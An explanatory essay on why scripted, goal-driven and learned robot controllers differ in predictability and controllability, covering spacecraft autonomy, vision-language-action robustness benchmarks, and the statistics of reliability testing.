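# Predictability and controllability as obstacles to deploying intelligent autonomous robots

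## Background: scripted, goal-driven and learned robots

Robots differ in how much they decide for themselves, and the people who deploy them often prefer one that decides very little. To turn a spacecraft, for example, engineers traditionally write two timed commands, such as one that turns a thruster on at 12 hours, 5 minutes and 27.2 seconds on day 13 and another that turns it off 2.3 seconds later. Alternatively, they can send a goal, such as pointing at an asteroid while the camera takes pictures, and let onboard software choose which thrusters to fire and when. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, around 2005) uses this contrast to explain why space missions so rarely flew software that pursues goals.

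The two timed commands are easy to check, because anyone on the team can work out how far a 2.3-second burst will turn the craft. But they aim the camera correctly only if the spacecraft starts out facing the way the team expected. A goal-based controller would allow for any drift, and would fire nothing if the camera already faced the asteroid. When conditions don't match the script, a scripted spacecraft usually has to abandon it and enter safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects itself and waits for instructions from Earth. This seldom matters on the long cruise between planets because, as Freed and colleagues point out, celestial mechanics accounts for most of what changes there. It matters a great deal around people, complicated machinery or natural processes that shift from hour to hour.

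The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves, handles or positions things. Engineers disagree about what autonomy is and grade it on different scales, but NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) has a workable definition: "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control". NASA adds that autonomy is neither artificial intelligence (AI) nor automation, though an autonomous system may use AI methods and often relies on automation. Automation here means carrying out steps that people fixed beforehand, as the thruster script does. The pointing goal calls for a little autonomy but no AI, because ordinary feedback control, which engineers have long known how to analyse, can hold a spacecraft on a target.

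### Four ways to run a robot

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and decides each movement as it is needed, so there is hardly any plan to inspect beforehand. People can check the operator's training, the controls and the communications link, but then they depend on the operator's eyes and reactions. The link also has to be open and fast, which is a serious restriction. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) reports that when a team in Würzburg began testing a new controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, it could send commands only live, during passes that lasted about 12 minutes at most.

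When a spacecraft follows a command sequence, people on the ground make every decision in advance. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Planners choose the observations, schedule them alongside the engineering work, turn the schedule into commands and check the commands against flight rules, the standing restrictions on what a spacecraft may do. For the Cassini mission to Saturn, they planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission and drafted the command sequence two years before it. They revised each part of the sequence about 20 weeks before it was due to run, to account for new discoveries and changes in the instruments.

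People can inspect nearly everything beforehand. The sequence fixes each task and its time, so a team with a good model of the spacecraft can also closely predict its temperatures, power and position. Afterwards they compare the predictions with the measurements sent back, and a match gives them good reason to think that all went well. Preparing a sequence takes considerable work, though. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planned satellite-repair spacecraft with two robotic arms, for which a highly qualified operator needs hours to days to write and verify a single arm operation.

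In goal-based commanding, people set the goals, priorities and limits in advance, and an onboard software planner chooses and schedules the robot's activities, revising them as conditions change. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes how this might work on a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Scientists enter their goals and may request more than the spacecraft can do, as long as they rank the requests. The team then simulates many possible flybys, examines those that come close to a limit, adjusts the goals and simulates again. It sends the goals to the spacecraft only once it is satisfied with the results.

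Operators can therefore inspect the goals and a range of simulated outcomes, but not the actual plan, which doesn't exist yet. Leaving the plan open lets the spacecraft respond to unexpected events. In one of the team's scenarios, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume. The planner points both cameras and a spectrometer at the plume, then reworks the map to lose as little coverage as possible. In another, a camera resets itself halfway through the mapping and the planner rearranges the remaining work. A conventional timed sequence has no branch for either event.

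There are many levels of autonomy between following a fixed sequence and planning freely. Freed and colleagues imagined mission managers loosening control in stages, first letting the software shift the timing of actions, then reorder them, then choose between methods of reaching a goal, and eventually decide which goals to pursue and which to drop. In their account, each stage makes the behaviour less predictable and more adaptive.

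A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Engineers decide what the training rewards and what range of conditions it covers. The training process determines the rest, and the network computes each action during operation. The Würzburg team's controller on InnoCube is small. Once a second it takes in 39 numbers describing the satellite's rotation, the state of its equipment and the magnetic field around it, and outputs three commands for the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing how fast they spin. The last round of training alone took a billion simulated time steps.

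People can inspect the reward, the training conditions and the simulation results. They can also open the network, since the file is only about 105 kilobytes, but they can't read its numbers as rules, and the satellite's software treats the network as a black box with inputs and outputs. Chapin and colleagues, who flew a learned policy themselves, acknowledge that engineers can analyse classical control methods mathematically for correctness but can't yet verify learned control to the same standard.

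Real machines mix these arrangements. In December 2025, InnoCube followed a command sequence that people had written beforehand, with one turn every two minutes, while the learned policy, a neural network, controlled how it made each turn.

### Three senses of predictability

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a robot will do or what limits it will stay within. The term covers at least three properties, and a robot may have some without the others.

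A controller is repeatable if the same input always produces the same action. Scripts are repeatable, and so is a trained network if its weights stay fixed and its designers leave out random choices. A robot with a repeatable controller can still behave differently each time, because its inputs are rarely the same twice. On 17 December 2025, Djebko and colleagues had the satellite InnoCube make the same turn six times in a row, starting each time from near rest. It took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle within one degree of its target. In a simulation of the same six turns, the satellite held its target for 82 to 84 seconds of each two-minute slot; in orbit, it did so for 24 to 76 seconds. The most likely cause of the variation in orbit is the reaction wheels, which sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed. The training had not modelled this problem, which had also delayed another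 turn earlier that month.

Boundedness means that people know the limits of a robot's actions but not which action it will take. The Würzburg team capped the speed of InnoCube's wheels, which limits how fast they can spin the satellite, and added a separate program that switches the network off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. If those limits hold, an engineer who can't predict the network's next action can still say that the satellite won't spin hard enough to strain its antennas. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. By that definition, a robot could be highly predictable even if nobody can foresee its individual moves.

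Intelligibility means that people can tell what the robot is doing and why. Operators need this most when a planner chooses the robot's actions. Castano and colleagues warn that a small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can make a planner choose a drastically different course of action that is still "nominal", meaning it correctly carries out what the operators wanted. A planner can also mask a failing part by scheduling around it. Comparing the measurements with a single expected run no longer works, so operators have to reconstruct which choices the planner made and why.

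Bystanders can't consult a robot's logs, so they must judge it by how it moves. Chapin and colleagues simulated a half-metre move by Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Both the standard controller and the learned policy reached the target, but the standard controller took a straight path while the learned policy drifted sideways on the way. An astronaut nearby would presumably find the straight path easier to anticipate.

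### Controllability

Controllability is how reliably people can stop, redirect or correct a robot before harm is done. Stopping helps only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for InnoCube, a satellite whose solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. Redirecting gives the robot a different goal or path while it is under way. Correcting fixes the cause of the robot's error, such as a bad plan or an incorrect model of its surroundings. How much time people have to intervene depends on the communication link and on how quickly things go wrong.

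Cassini was predictable but not very controllable. Its team knew long in advance what the spacecraft should do at any given moment, but a radio signal takes more than an hour to reach Saturn, so nobody on Earth could have stepped in in time if something had gone wrong during a brief observation.

Astrobee showed the reverse on 27 May 2025, when Chapin and colleagues let their learned policy fly it aboard the station for about seven minutes. The first attempt to dock failed. The team could not establish why, though it suspects that the robot misjudged its position. When the position error passed a threshold set for the policy, onboard software switched Astrobee back to its standard controller, which held it still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked despite a loss of signal in the meantime. Nobody had foreseen the failure or could fully explain it afterwards,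 but it did no harm. This single case shows that the arrangement can work, but is not enough to estimate how often it would.

### The choice between them

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Verifying the thruster script would confirm that it fires the right thruster for 2.3 seconds, and validating it would show whether that burst gets the asteroid into the picture.

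Both checks are far easier on a script, which is a good reason to prefer one. Freed and colleagues wanted intelligent control to succeed, but they found it easy to understand why mission managers distrusted it, because the software makes decisions too complex for conventional programs, its behaviour is hard to inspect and so hard to evaluate, and a mission that adopts custom-built software is often the first to use it. NASA's Remote Agent was meant to run a spacecraft for a whole mission, but it got only partial control for two weeks.

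The same paper also has evidence on the other side. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, software that planned and adjusted its own work ran an experimental water-recycling plant with around 200 sensors and actuators. The plant ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. For the first three months the engineers insisted on having someone there overnight, and then they decided this was unnecessary. Staff could walk over and turn a valve if they needed to, so the plant's record is weak evidence about a probe near Neptune. The engineers also came to trust the software by working alongside it for months, and a spacecraft on its first and only flight can't provide that kind of evidence.

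A scripted robot is easy to vouch for, but it misses unexpected opportunities such as the plume over Triton, and it stops when conditions depart from the plan. A planner or a learned policy could do better in those situations, but they are also the ones people had the least opportunity to examine beforehand. Anyone deploying such a robot has to decide how much ability to predict its behavior to give up for better performance, and how far good limits and a dependable way to intervene can make up for that loss.

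## Why more capable control is harder to predict

The simplest reason why more capable control is harder to predict is that a robot could do more things next when engineers let its software adjust the timing, order or method of its work. Some of the other causes affect even ordinary software, and others shrink as a robot gets better at its job.

### Plans that branch

If a rover has ten activities planned for a day, and each may end early, on time or late, then each activity triples the number of possible histories. The full day has 3^10 = 59,049.

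A command sequence allows for these differences by including time margins. If a drive usually takes 40 minutes and its slot lasts an hour, the rover waits for the rest of the hour. The next activity starts at the same time however long the drive takes within that hour, so the team can plan for a single timeline. The only case the script doesn't cover is a drive that overruns its slot.

An onboard planner uses the spare time. It might start the next activity early, add an observation, or drop one because the drive drained the battery. It could therefore behave in up to 59,049 different ways, one for each history. Most histories probably wouldn't lead to distinct behaviour, because a planner will often make the same choice after a drive that ends on time as after one that ends slightly late. However, nobody can tell which histories matter without examining them, and simulating them all at one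 minute each would take 41 days. With twenty activities there would be about 3.5 billion histories. If the planner may also reorder the work, ten activities have 3,628,800 possible orders, though rules about what must come first exclude many of them.

Planning around a single sequence of events also wastes time. A rover that waits 20 minutes in each of ten slots a day loses three hours and 20 minutes. Engineers gave NASA's Perseverance rover an onboard planner partly to recover this kind of lost time.

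### Programs that run side by side

A robot usually runs many programs at once, such as one for the arm and another for the radio. In a race condition, the result depends on when each program happens to act. Suppose 100 watts are available and the arm and radio each need 60. If both programs check the supply at nearly the same moment, both read 100 watts and switch on, and the robot tries to draw 120. If one had checked slightly later, it would have read 40 watts and waited.

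In a deadlock, programs wait for each other forever. The arm program has reserved the camera and is waiting for some memory, while the picture program has reserved the memory and is waiting for the camera. An engineer reading either program on its own would not notice a mistake.

These faults are hard to foresee because the steps can interleave in so many ways. Two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 orders, and perhaps only a few of those cause trouble. Freed and colleagues explain that autonomous systems are particularly prone to such faults because their tasks have to cooperate in real time while exchanging messages without a common schedule. In NASA's Remote Agent, an exhaustive method called model checking found several such errors that ordinary testing had missed, and another one deadlocked the software in flight.

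### Mistaken models and mistaken perceptions

A planner predicts the results of its actions from a model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model allows three minutes for a camera to warm up, but the camera needs five in the cold, the planner will produce a valid schedule that yields useless pictures. An engineer who checks only the planner's reasoning will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the model.

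Freed and colleagues distinguish the general-purpose "engine" of such software from the knowledge that experts put into it, and warn that the software is only as reliable as its models. Software researchers wrote the Remote Agent's models with the spacecraft's engineers and had to revise them many times, partly because the engineers' own understanding of the spacecraft kept changing. The team later recommended tools that would let spacecraft experts write the models themselves.

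People can also make an accurate model wrong. An astronaut might take over a job from a robot and forget to turn a valve, or put a tool back at a slightly different angle. When the robot resumes, its model no longer matches the situation. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from workshops of engineers and social scientists, likewise counts handovers between people and machines as a source of dangerous failures.

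Even a correct model helps little if the robot misreads its surroundings. A rover that mistakes a shadow for a rock will steer around the shadow, and an engineer could predict the detour only by predicting the mistake. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes how image noise, dead pixels, motion blur and lighting changes cause learned controllers to misjudge the edges of objects or how far a task has progressed. For example, an arm that places objects in a basket will move to the basket with an empty gripper if its controller wrongly registers a successful grasp.

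In the same tests, small movement errors from a slightly miscalibrated motor or a delayed actuator also led to large failures later on. Each action starts where the last one ended, so a gripper that begins a few millimetres off can soon reach positions not covered in training.

### Learned policies in unfamiliar conditions

The designers of a learned policy often train it on demonstrations, and nobody has specified what it should do in situations unlike them.

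Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on a simulated robot arm, using a standard set of tasks called LIBERO. It then changed the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects or the image quality. One model, π0, completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and 6.6% when the arm's starting pose changed.

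Newer models do better on the same tests. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 attempts on the original tasks and in 8,027 of 10,030 on the changed ones. *GenPA* (2026), which introduces a policy adapted from an image generator, also includes results for π0.5, the successor to π0.

| Change in the simulation | π0, from Fei and colleagues | ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* | π0.5, from *GenPA* |
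|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 65.7% | 72.2% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4% | 79.1% | 86.8% |
| Light | 79.6% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

The wording row is only a rough comparison, because the *GenPA* tests removed stray text from the instructions. Still, the improvement within about a year is large, and the 2025 figures no longer represent the state of the field. A score on familiar tasks is still a poor guide to a score on altered ones. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on the original tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fell to 73.91% when the tasks were altered, while a model that had ranked below several others kept 85.31%.

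When Fei and colleagues looked into why the models failed, they found that extra objects on the table barely affected several of them, but moving the target object did, which suggests that the models had memorised where to reach. One model did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup anyway. Results had stayed steady when instructions were reworded because the model was ignoring the words, not because it understood them. *RobustVLA* gives a different explanation for the models it covers, shallow keyword matching, but in either case an operator who relies on instructions to steer the robot would be misled.

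These are simulations, and physical tests are smaller. *GenPA* tested policies on one robot arm that had to unplug a USB connector and insert it in another port, with 50 attempts for each policy in each condition. π0.5 succeeded 37 times in ordinary light, 38 times with distracting objects in view, and 12 times when the light from a phone replaced the room lighting. The paper's own policy fell from 46 successes to 26. Unfamiliar camera positions also caused failures on real robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a policy trained on several viewpoints succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a headphone stand task from a new viewpoint. An improved training method raised that to 14, and the improved policy closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts.

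By contrast, *RoboLab* (2026) found that policies in simulation kept success rates of 90 to 100% through changes of shadow and colour and a 500-fold range of brightness. Both results could be right, because the USB task needs unusual precision and a real camera in poor light produces noise that a simulator may not reproduce. *RoboLab* also found that success depended on keeping the robot's wrist camera close to its usual position. This fits with an experiment by Fei and colleagues, who blacked out the outside camera and found that models with a wrist camera could still complete many tasks. A robot that depends on its wrist camera may therefore keep working when the room's lighting changes but fail if someone knocks the camera out of position.

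### Random sampling

Some controllers also make random choices. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws one at random. If it plans for a robot and gives "grasp the handle" a probability of 90% and "grasp the rim" 10%, the robot has a 35% chance of choosing the handle ten times in a row. Many vision-language-action models generate movements by refining random noise in several steps into a series of joint positions, so different noise can produce a different movement.

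In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how repeatable such policies are on a physical arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones, and Cowling scored 1,340 attempts. In twelve cases, he ran the same trained network twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls, which gave 120 pairs of attempts. In 40 of those pairs, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If every attempt had been an independent draw at the average success rate, the expected number would have been 44.

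That doesn't prove random sampling was responsible, because the operator put the balls back by hand each time and the light in the room varied. Restoring the brighter light of the demonstrations had no consistent effect. One policy rose from 2 successes in 50 to 8, while another fell from 15 to 10, though that drop could be chance.

Randomness during training also makes behavior harder to predict. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four networks scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10, largely because some often failed to start moving. An engineer who tests one of these networks therefore learns rather little about how the others will perform.

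### Why deterministic code can still surprise people

Removing the random draws makes a controller repeatable, or deterministic. *Assured Autonomy* recommends this because engineers can then reproduce a failure by replaying the recorded inputs, which helps them trace its cause.

Determinism helps much less before a run than after it, because nobody has the inputs yet. Suppose a rover steers left around any rock wider than 20 centimetres and drives over smaller ones. If its camera measures a rock at 19.9 centimetres one day and 20.1 the next, the rover takes a different route, which changes its camera images and later decisions, even though the code is deterministic. Race conditions add to the problem, because the order in which programs run can depend on tiny delays that no one records.

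The *GenPA* policy, for example, computes its movements in a single pass, without refining random noise. In simulation this did not lower its success rate, which was 82.3% on altered tasks, against 81.5% for a comparable version that did refine noise. But the same policy fell from 46 successes to 26 under the phone light, so removing the randomness did not remove the larger source of uncertainty.

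Prediction also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in some particular way, such as producing a given output. Engineers can still prove that a particular script closes a thruster after 2.3 seconds, so the theorem doesn't make all software unpredictable in principle. One reason to keep a controller simple is to keep such proofs practical.

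### Several robots at once

Robots that are predictable one at a time may not be predictable together. For example, two delivery robots might each avoid obstacles by moving to whichever side of a corridor has more room. When they meet head-on, both choose the same side and block each other again. Someone who tested each robot in an empty corridor would not see this. Each added robot also multiplies the number of possible outcomes. If each of five robots has four possible next moves, the group has 4^5 = 1,024 possible combinations of moves.

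*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian's view that complex AI agents show behaviours that appear only when they interact with the world and with other agents. Rahwan and Cebrian assert this without measuring how often it happens. The corridor example suggests that simple agents can show such behaviours too.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

People who work near a robot have a narrower problem, which is to predict where its arm is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) describes two ways to make this easy and shows that they can conflict. The paper calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

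Their model assumes that people expect a robot to act efficiently. Every path has a cost C, which could be its length. For an observer who knows the goal, the probability of a path falls as its cost rises:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest. An observer who doesn't know the goal reasons in the opposite direction, from the part of the path already visible:

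P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(V(start) − C(path so far) − V(now))

Here V is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start or from the robot's current position. A goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a wasteful way to get there. A path is legible if it gives the correct goal a high probability, especially early in the motion.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart and a gripper starts 50 centimetres back, midway between them. Cost is distance in units of 10 centimetres, and both cups are equally likely at first. Halfway along a straight line to the left cup, the gripper is 25.5 centimetres from that cup and 29.2 from the other, and the formula gives the left cup a probability of only 59%. If the gripper swings 10 centimetres further left at that point, the distances are 25.5 and 35.4 centimetres, and the probability rises to 73%. The detour makes the path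 more legible, but also about 7% longer and therefore less predictable than the straight line.

Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported the models and confirmed that the two properties can conflict. Exaggeration helps only up to a point, however. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. With novice observers, legibility improved within the limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. A more capable motion planner therefore need not be harder to read if its designers include the observer in what it optimises.

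### The argument from superior intelligence

These difficulties have specific causes that engineers can work on. Some people make the more general argument that some unpredictability is unavoidable, because a less intelligent mind can't foresee the actions of a more intelligent one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of this argument in 1993. He observed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future" once machines became more intelligent than the writers themselves.

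Yampolskiy turned the idea into a short proof by contradiction and repeated it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict all of its decisions.

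Yampolskiy's proof infers too quickly that anyone who can predict a decision is smart enough to make it. A weak chess player can predict every move of a chess program by running an exact copy of it. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the copy is then doing the predicting, but engineers always work with such aids, so a proof about unaided people is of little use to them. Their practical limit is that the copy needs the same inputs as the original. They can easily copy a chess position, but not the light and dust that a rover will meet next week.

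Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that beat guessing. He denies only that they can foresee each specific action precisely and consistently, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. No robot in the tests above is smarter than a person, so a remark he quotes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI theory, is more relevant to them. A system less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to consider. When an arm asked for tomato sauce reaches for the soup, the action is hard to foresee because the arm's errors are so unlike a person's.

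### Predicting the outcome instead

The best-known reply, which comes from chess, is that greater skill makes actions harder to predict but outcomes easier to predict. A spectator can't say which move a much stronger player will make, since anyone who could would play as well, but can say with confidence who will win. Yampolskiy himself uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show that the moves are unpredictable. Its developers knew that it would try to win, but not which moves it would make. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

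A parallel from physics is Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld's work, cited by Yampolskiy, on simple simulated systems whose details can't be predicted by any shortcut. They found that they could still predict the systems' large-scale behaviour by using a coarser description that ignores those details.

Cowling's results partly support the reply. ACT, a policy he trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, 18 of 40 after 50, and 37 of 40 after 100. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, two attempts will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 5% for the first version, 50% for the second and 14% for the third. The least and most trained versions are both fairly predictable in this sense, and the middle one is the least predictable. Managers who distrust capable robots in general may be reacting to robots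 with middling success rates.

So an operator can often make a sound prediction of the outcome without predicting the actions. But outcomes are easier to predict in chess, which has three advantages that robots lack: the rules define winning exactly, nothing off the board matters, and every game starts from the same position.

One reason is that a more capable controller may pursue the wrong goal. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. One type of policy trained on them failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from the demonstrations, that type of policy failed to start in 15 of 150. The first version had most likely learned from the idle frames to stay still. It did so very reliably, but that competence made the outcome predictable only to someone who knew what the policy had learned.

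Side effects are another problem, because we can correctly predict that a robot will reach its goal without knowing what it will do on the way. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless paths to any desirable state, most of them unsafe or with harmful side effects. A robot designed only to fetch a cup meets its goal even if it breaks a vase. In Cowling's tests, the arm hit the basket in 25 attempts, the table in 19 and a camera in 4. These collisions mattered little with a hobby arm and felt balls, but they would matter with a heavier machine.

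Finally, confidence in a chess player rests on a record of games under the same rules, whereas a robot's record covers only the conditions in which people tested it. An operator who had watched the *GenPA* policy succeed 46 times in 50 would have been right to expect success the next day in the same room, but badly wrong if the lights had gone out and someone had brought a phone. Some predictions hold even in untested conditions. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested that people who can't foresee what a superior machine will do can still rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Similarly, whatever its network computes, a 60-centimetre arm bolted to a table can't hit anyone standing two metres away unless it throws something.

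## What testing can and cannot show

A robot that passes every test may still fail fairly often, because a short run of successes can be luck. For example, the learned policy that closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts might fail almost one time in ten. Probability theory gives the number of consecutive successes needed to support a stronger claim.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails with probability p each time it does a job. It gets through one job with probability 1 − p, and through n independent jobs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p need a run so long that a robot with failure probability p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

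(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. To claim that a rover's planner ruins fewer than one mission day in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 simulated days without a failure. If each simulated day takes a real day, the testing takes more than eight years.

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial a day |
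|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for one in 1,000 to about 4,740 trials.

Laboratories usually test learned policies on a much smaller scale. In the 2026 USB test in *GenPA*, the best policy succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 81% to 98%. A laboratory needs more than 400 attempts with each policy to reliably tell one that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Simulated attempts are easier to run in large numbers. ABot-M0 succeeded in 8,027 of 10,030 altered tasks, so its success rate is within a percentage point of 80%, but only in that simulator.

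The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that test conditions represent the robot's real work. These assumptions often fail for robots. Driving across the same test yard 3,000 times is close to repeating one trial 3,000 times, and the USB policy did much worse when the lighting changed.

Finally, it assumes that the software stays the same. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. NASA faced this problem in May 1999, when the Remote Agent deadlocked while controlling the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that engineers found the fault the same day and wrote a patch. The mission team decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough and the fault seemed very unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent then completed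 its remaining objectives with the fault still in place.

A robot that learns while it works keeps changing its own software, so its record partly describes controllers it no longer uses. Retraining has a similar effect, as the uneven scores of Cowling's four networks showed. *Assured Autonomy* therefore treats assurance as dependent on context and impossible to establish once and for all.

### Claims too strong to test

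Aircraft flight-control software is typically required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm that software meets this requirement. Software that just meets it runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Even then, one failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

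Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to save time. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. This is enough only if the versions fail independently, and showing this by experiment at such low failure rates would also take too long.

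There is an exception for software that makes decisions rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The expected test time is

R × K × t / P

where R is the time to test one input, K is how many inputs arrive per unit of time in real use, t is the length of the mission and P is the allowed probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second and the same one-in-a-billion target, a controller that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A planner that produces one schedule a day is closer to this second case, and hardly any rover needs such a strict target. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow programs usually take much longer than a tenth of a second per input, and that someone or something also has to judge whether each answer is correct.

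In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/p rule a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND study, says it would take 225 years to show that the cars are 20% safer than people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and called for new test methods and regulation that adapts as evidence arrives.

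One reply was to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and air bags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. This is reasonable but assumes that driverless cars crash in much the same ways as human drivers do. A system that crashed rarely but at full speed could have a high death rate despite its low crash rate.

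Larger fleets also gather evidence faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks to drive the distance that takes 100 cars 12 years, and called widespread deployment the true test. But the public bears the risk while that evidence is gathered, and a mission that builds only one spacecraft cannot test this way. Freed and colleagues similarly compare such missions with airliners, whose automation goes through extensive flight tests and then works beside pilots who can take over at once.

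Specialists in software reliability largely accept these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, was more hopeful. He combined reliability predictions with safety criteria and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that this could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software, which is a more modest aim than proving a failure rate of one in a billion.

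### Simulating the exact script

A command sequence avoids much of this problem. The trial count applies to claims about many different situations, but a team that simulates a command sequence is testing the exact list that the spacecraft will carry out, so it doesn't need to know how the spacecraft would handle thousands of other lists. If a command would turn the camera towards the Sun, the team can see this and correct it before sending the sequence.

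With an onboard planner, the team must also test the branching plans. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, explain that engineers could try to test every path through traditional flight software, but not through software that must respond to an immense number of situations. For the Remote Agent, engineers tested selected scenarios and separately checked the models that the software reasoned from. Havelund and colleagues add that the best test equipment was in heavy demand and ran no faster than real time, so engineers tried most variations on simpler equipment. The engineers found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs that way in 18 months.

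Even when a simulation runs the exact script a robot will follow, its predictions are only as accurate as its model of the robot and its surroundings. InnoCube's simulation didn't include the reaction wheels sometimes failing to respond to commands at low speed, so the satellite held its target for much less time in orbit than predicted. Similarly, if a team misjudges the soil, a simulated rover can cross sand that would trap the real one.

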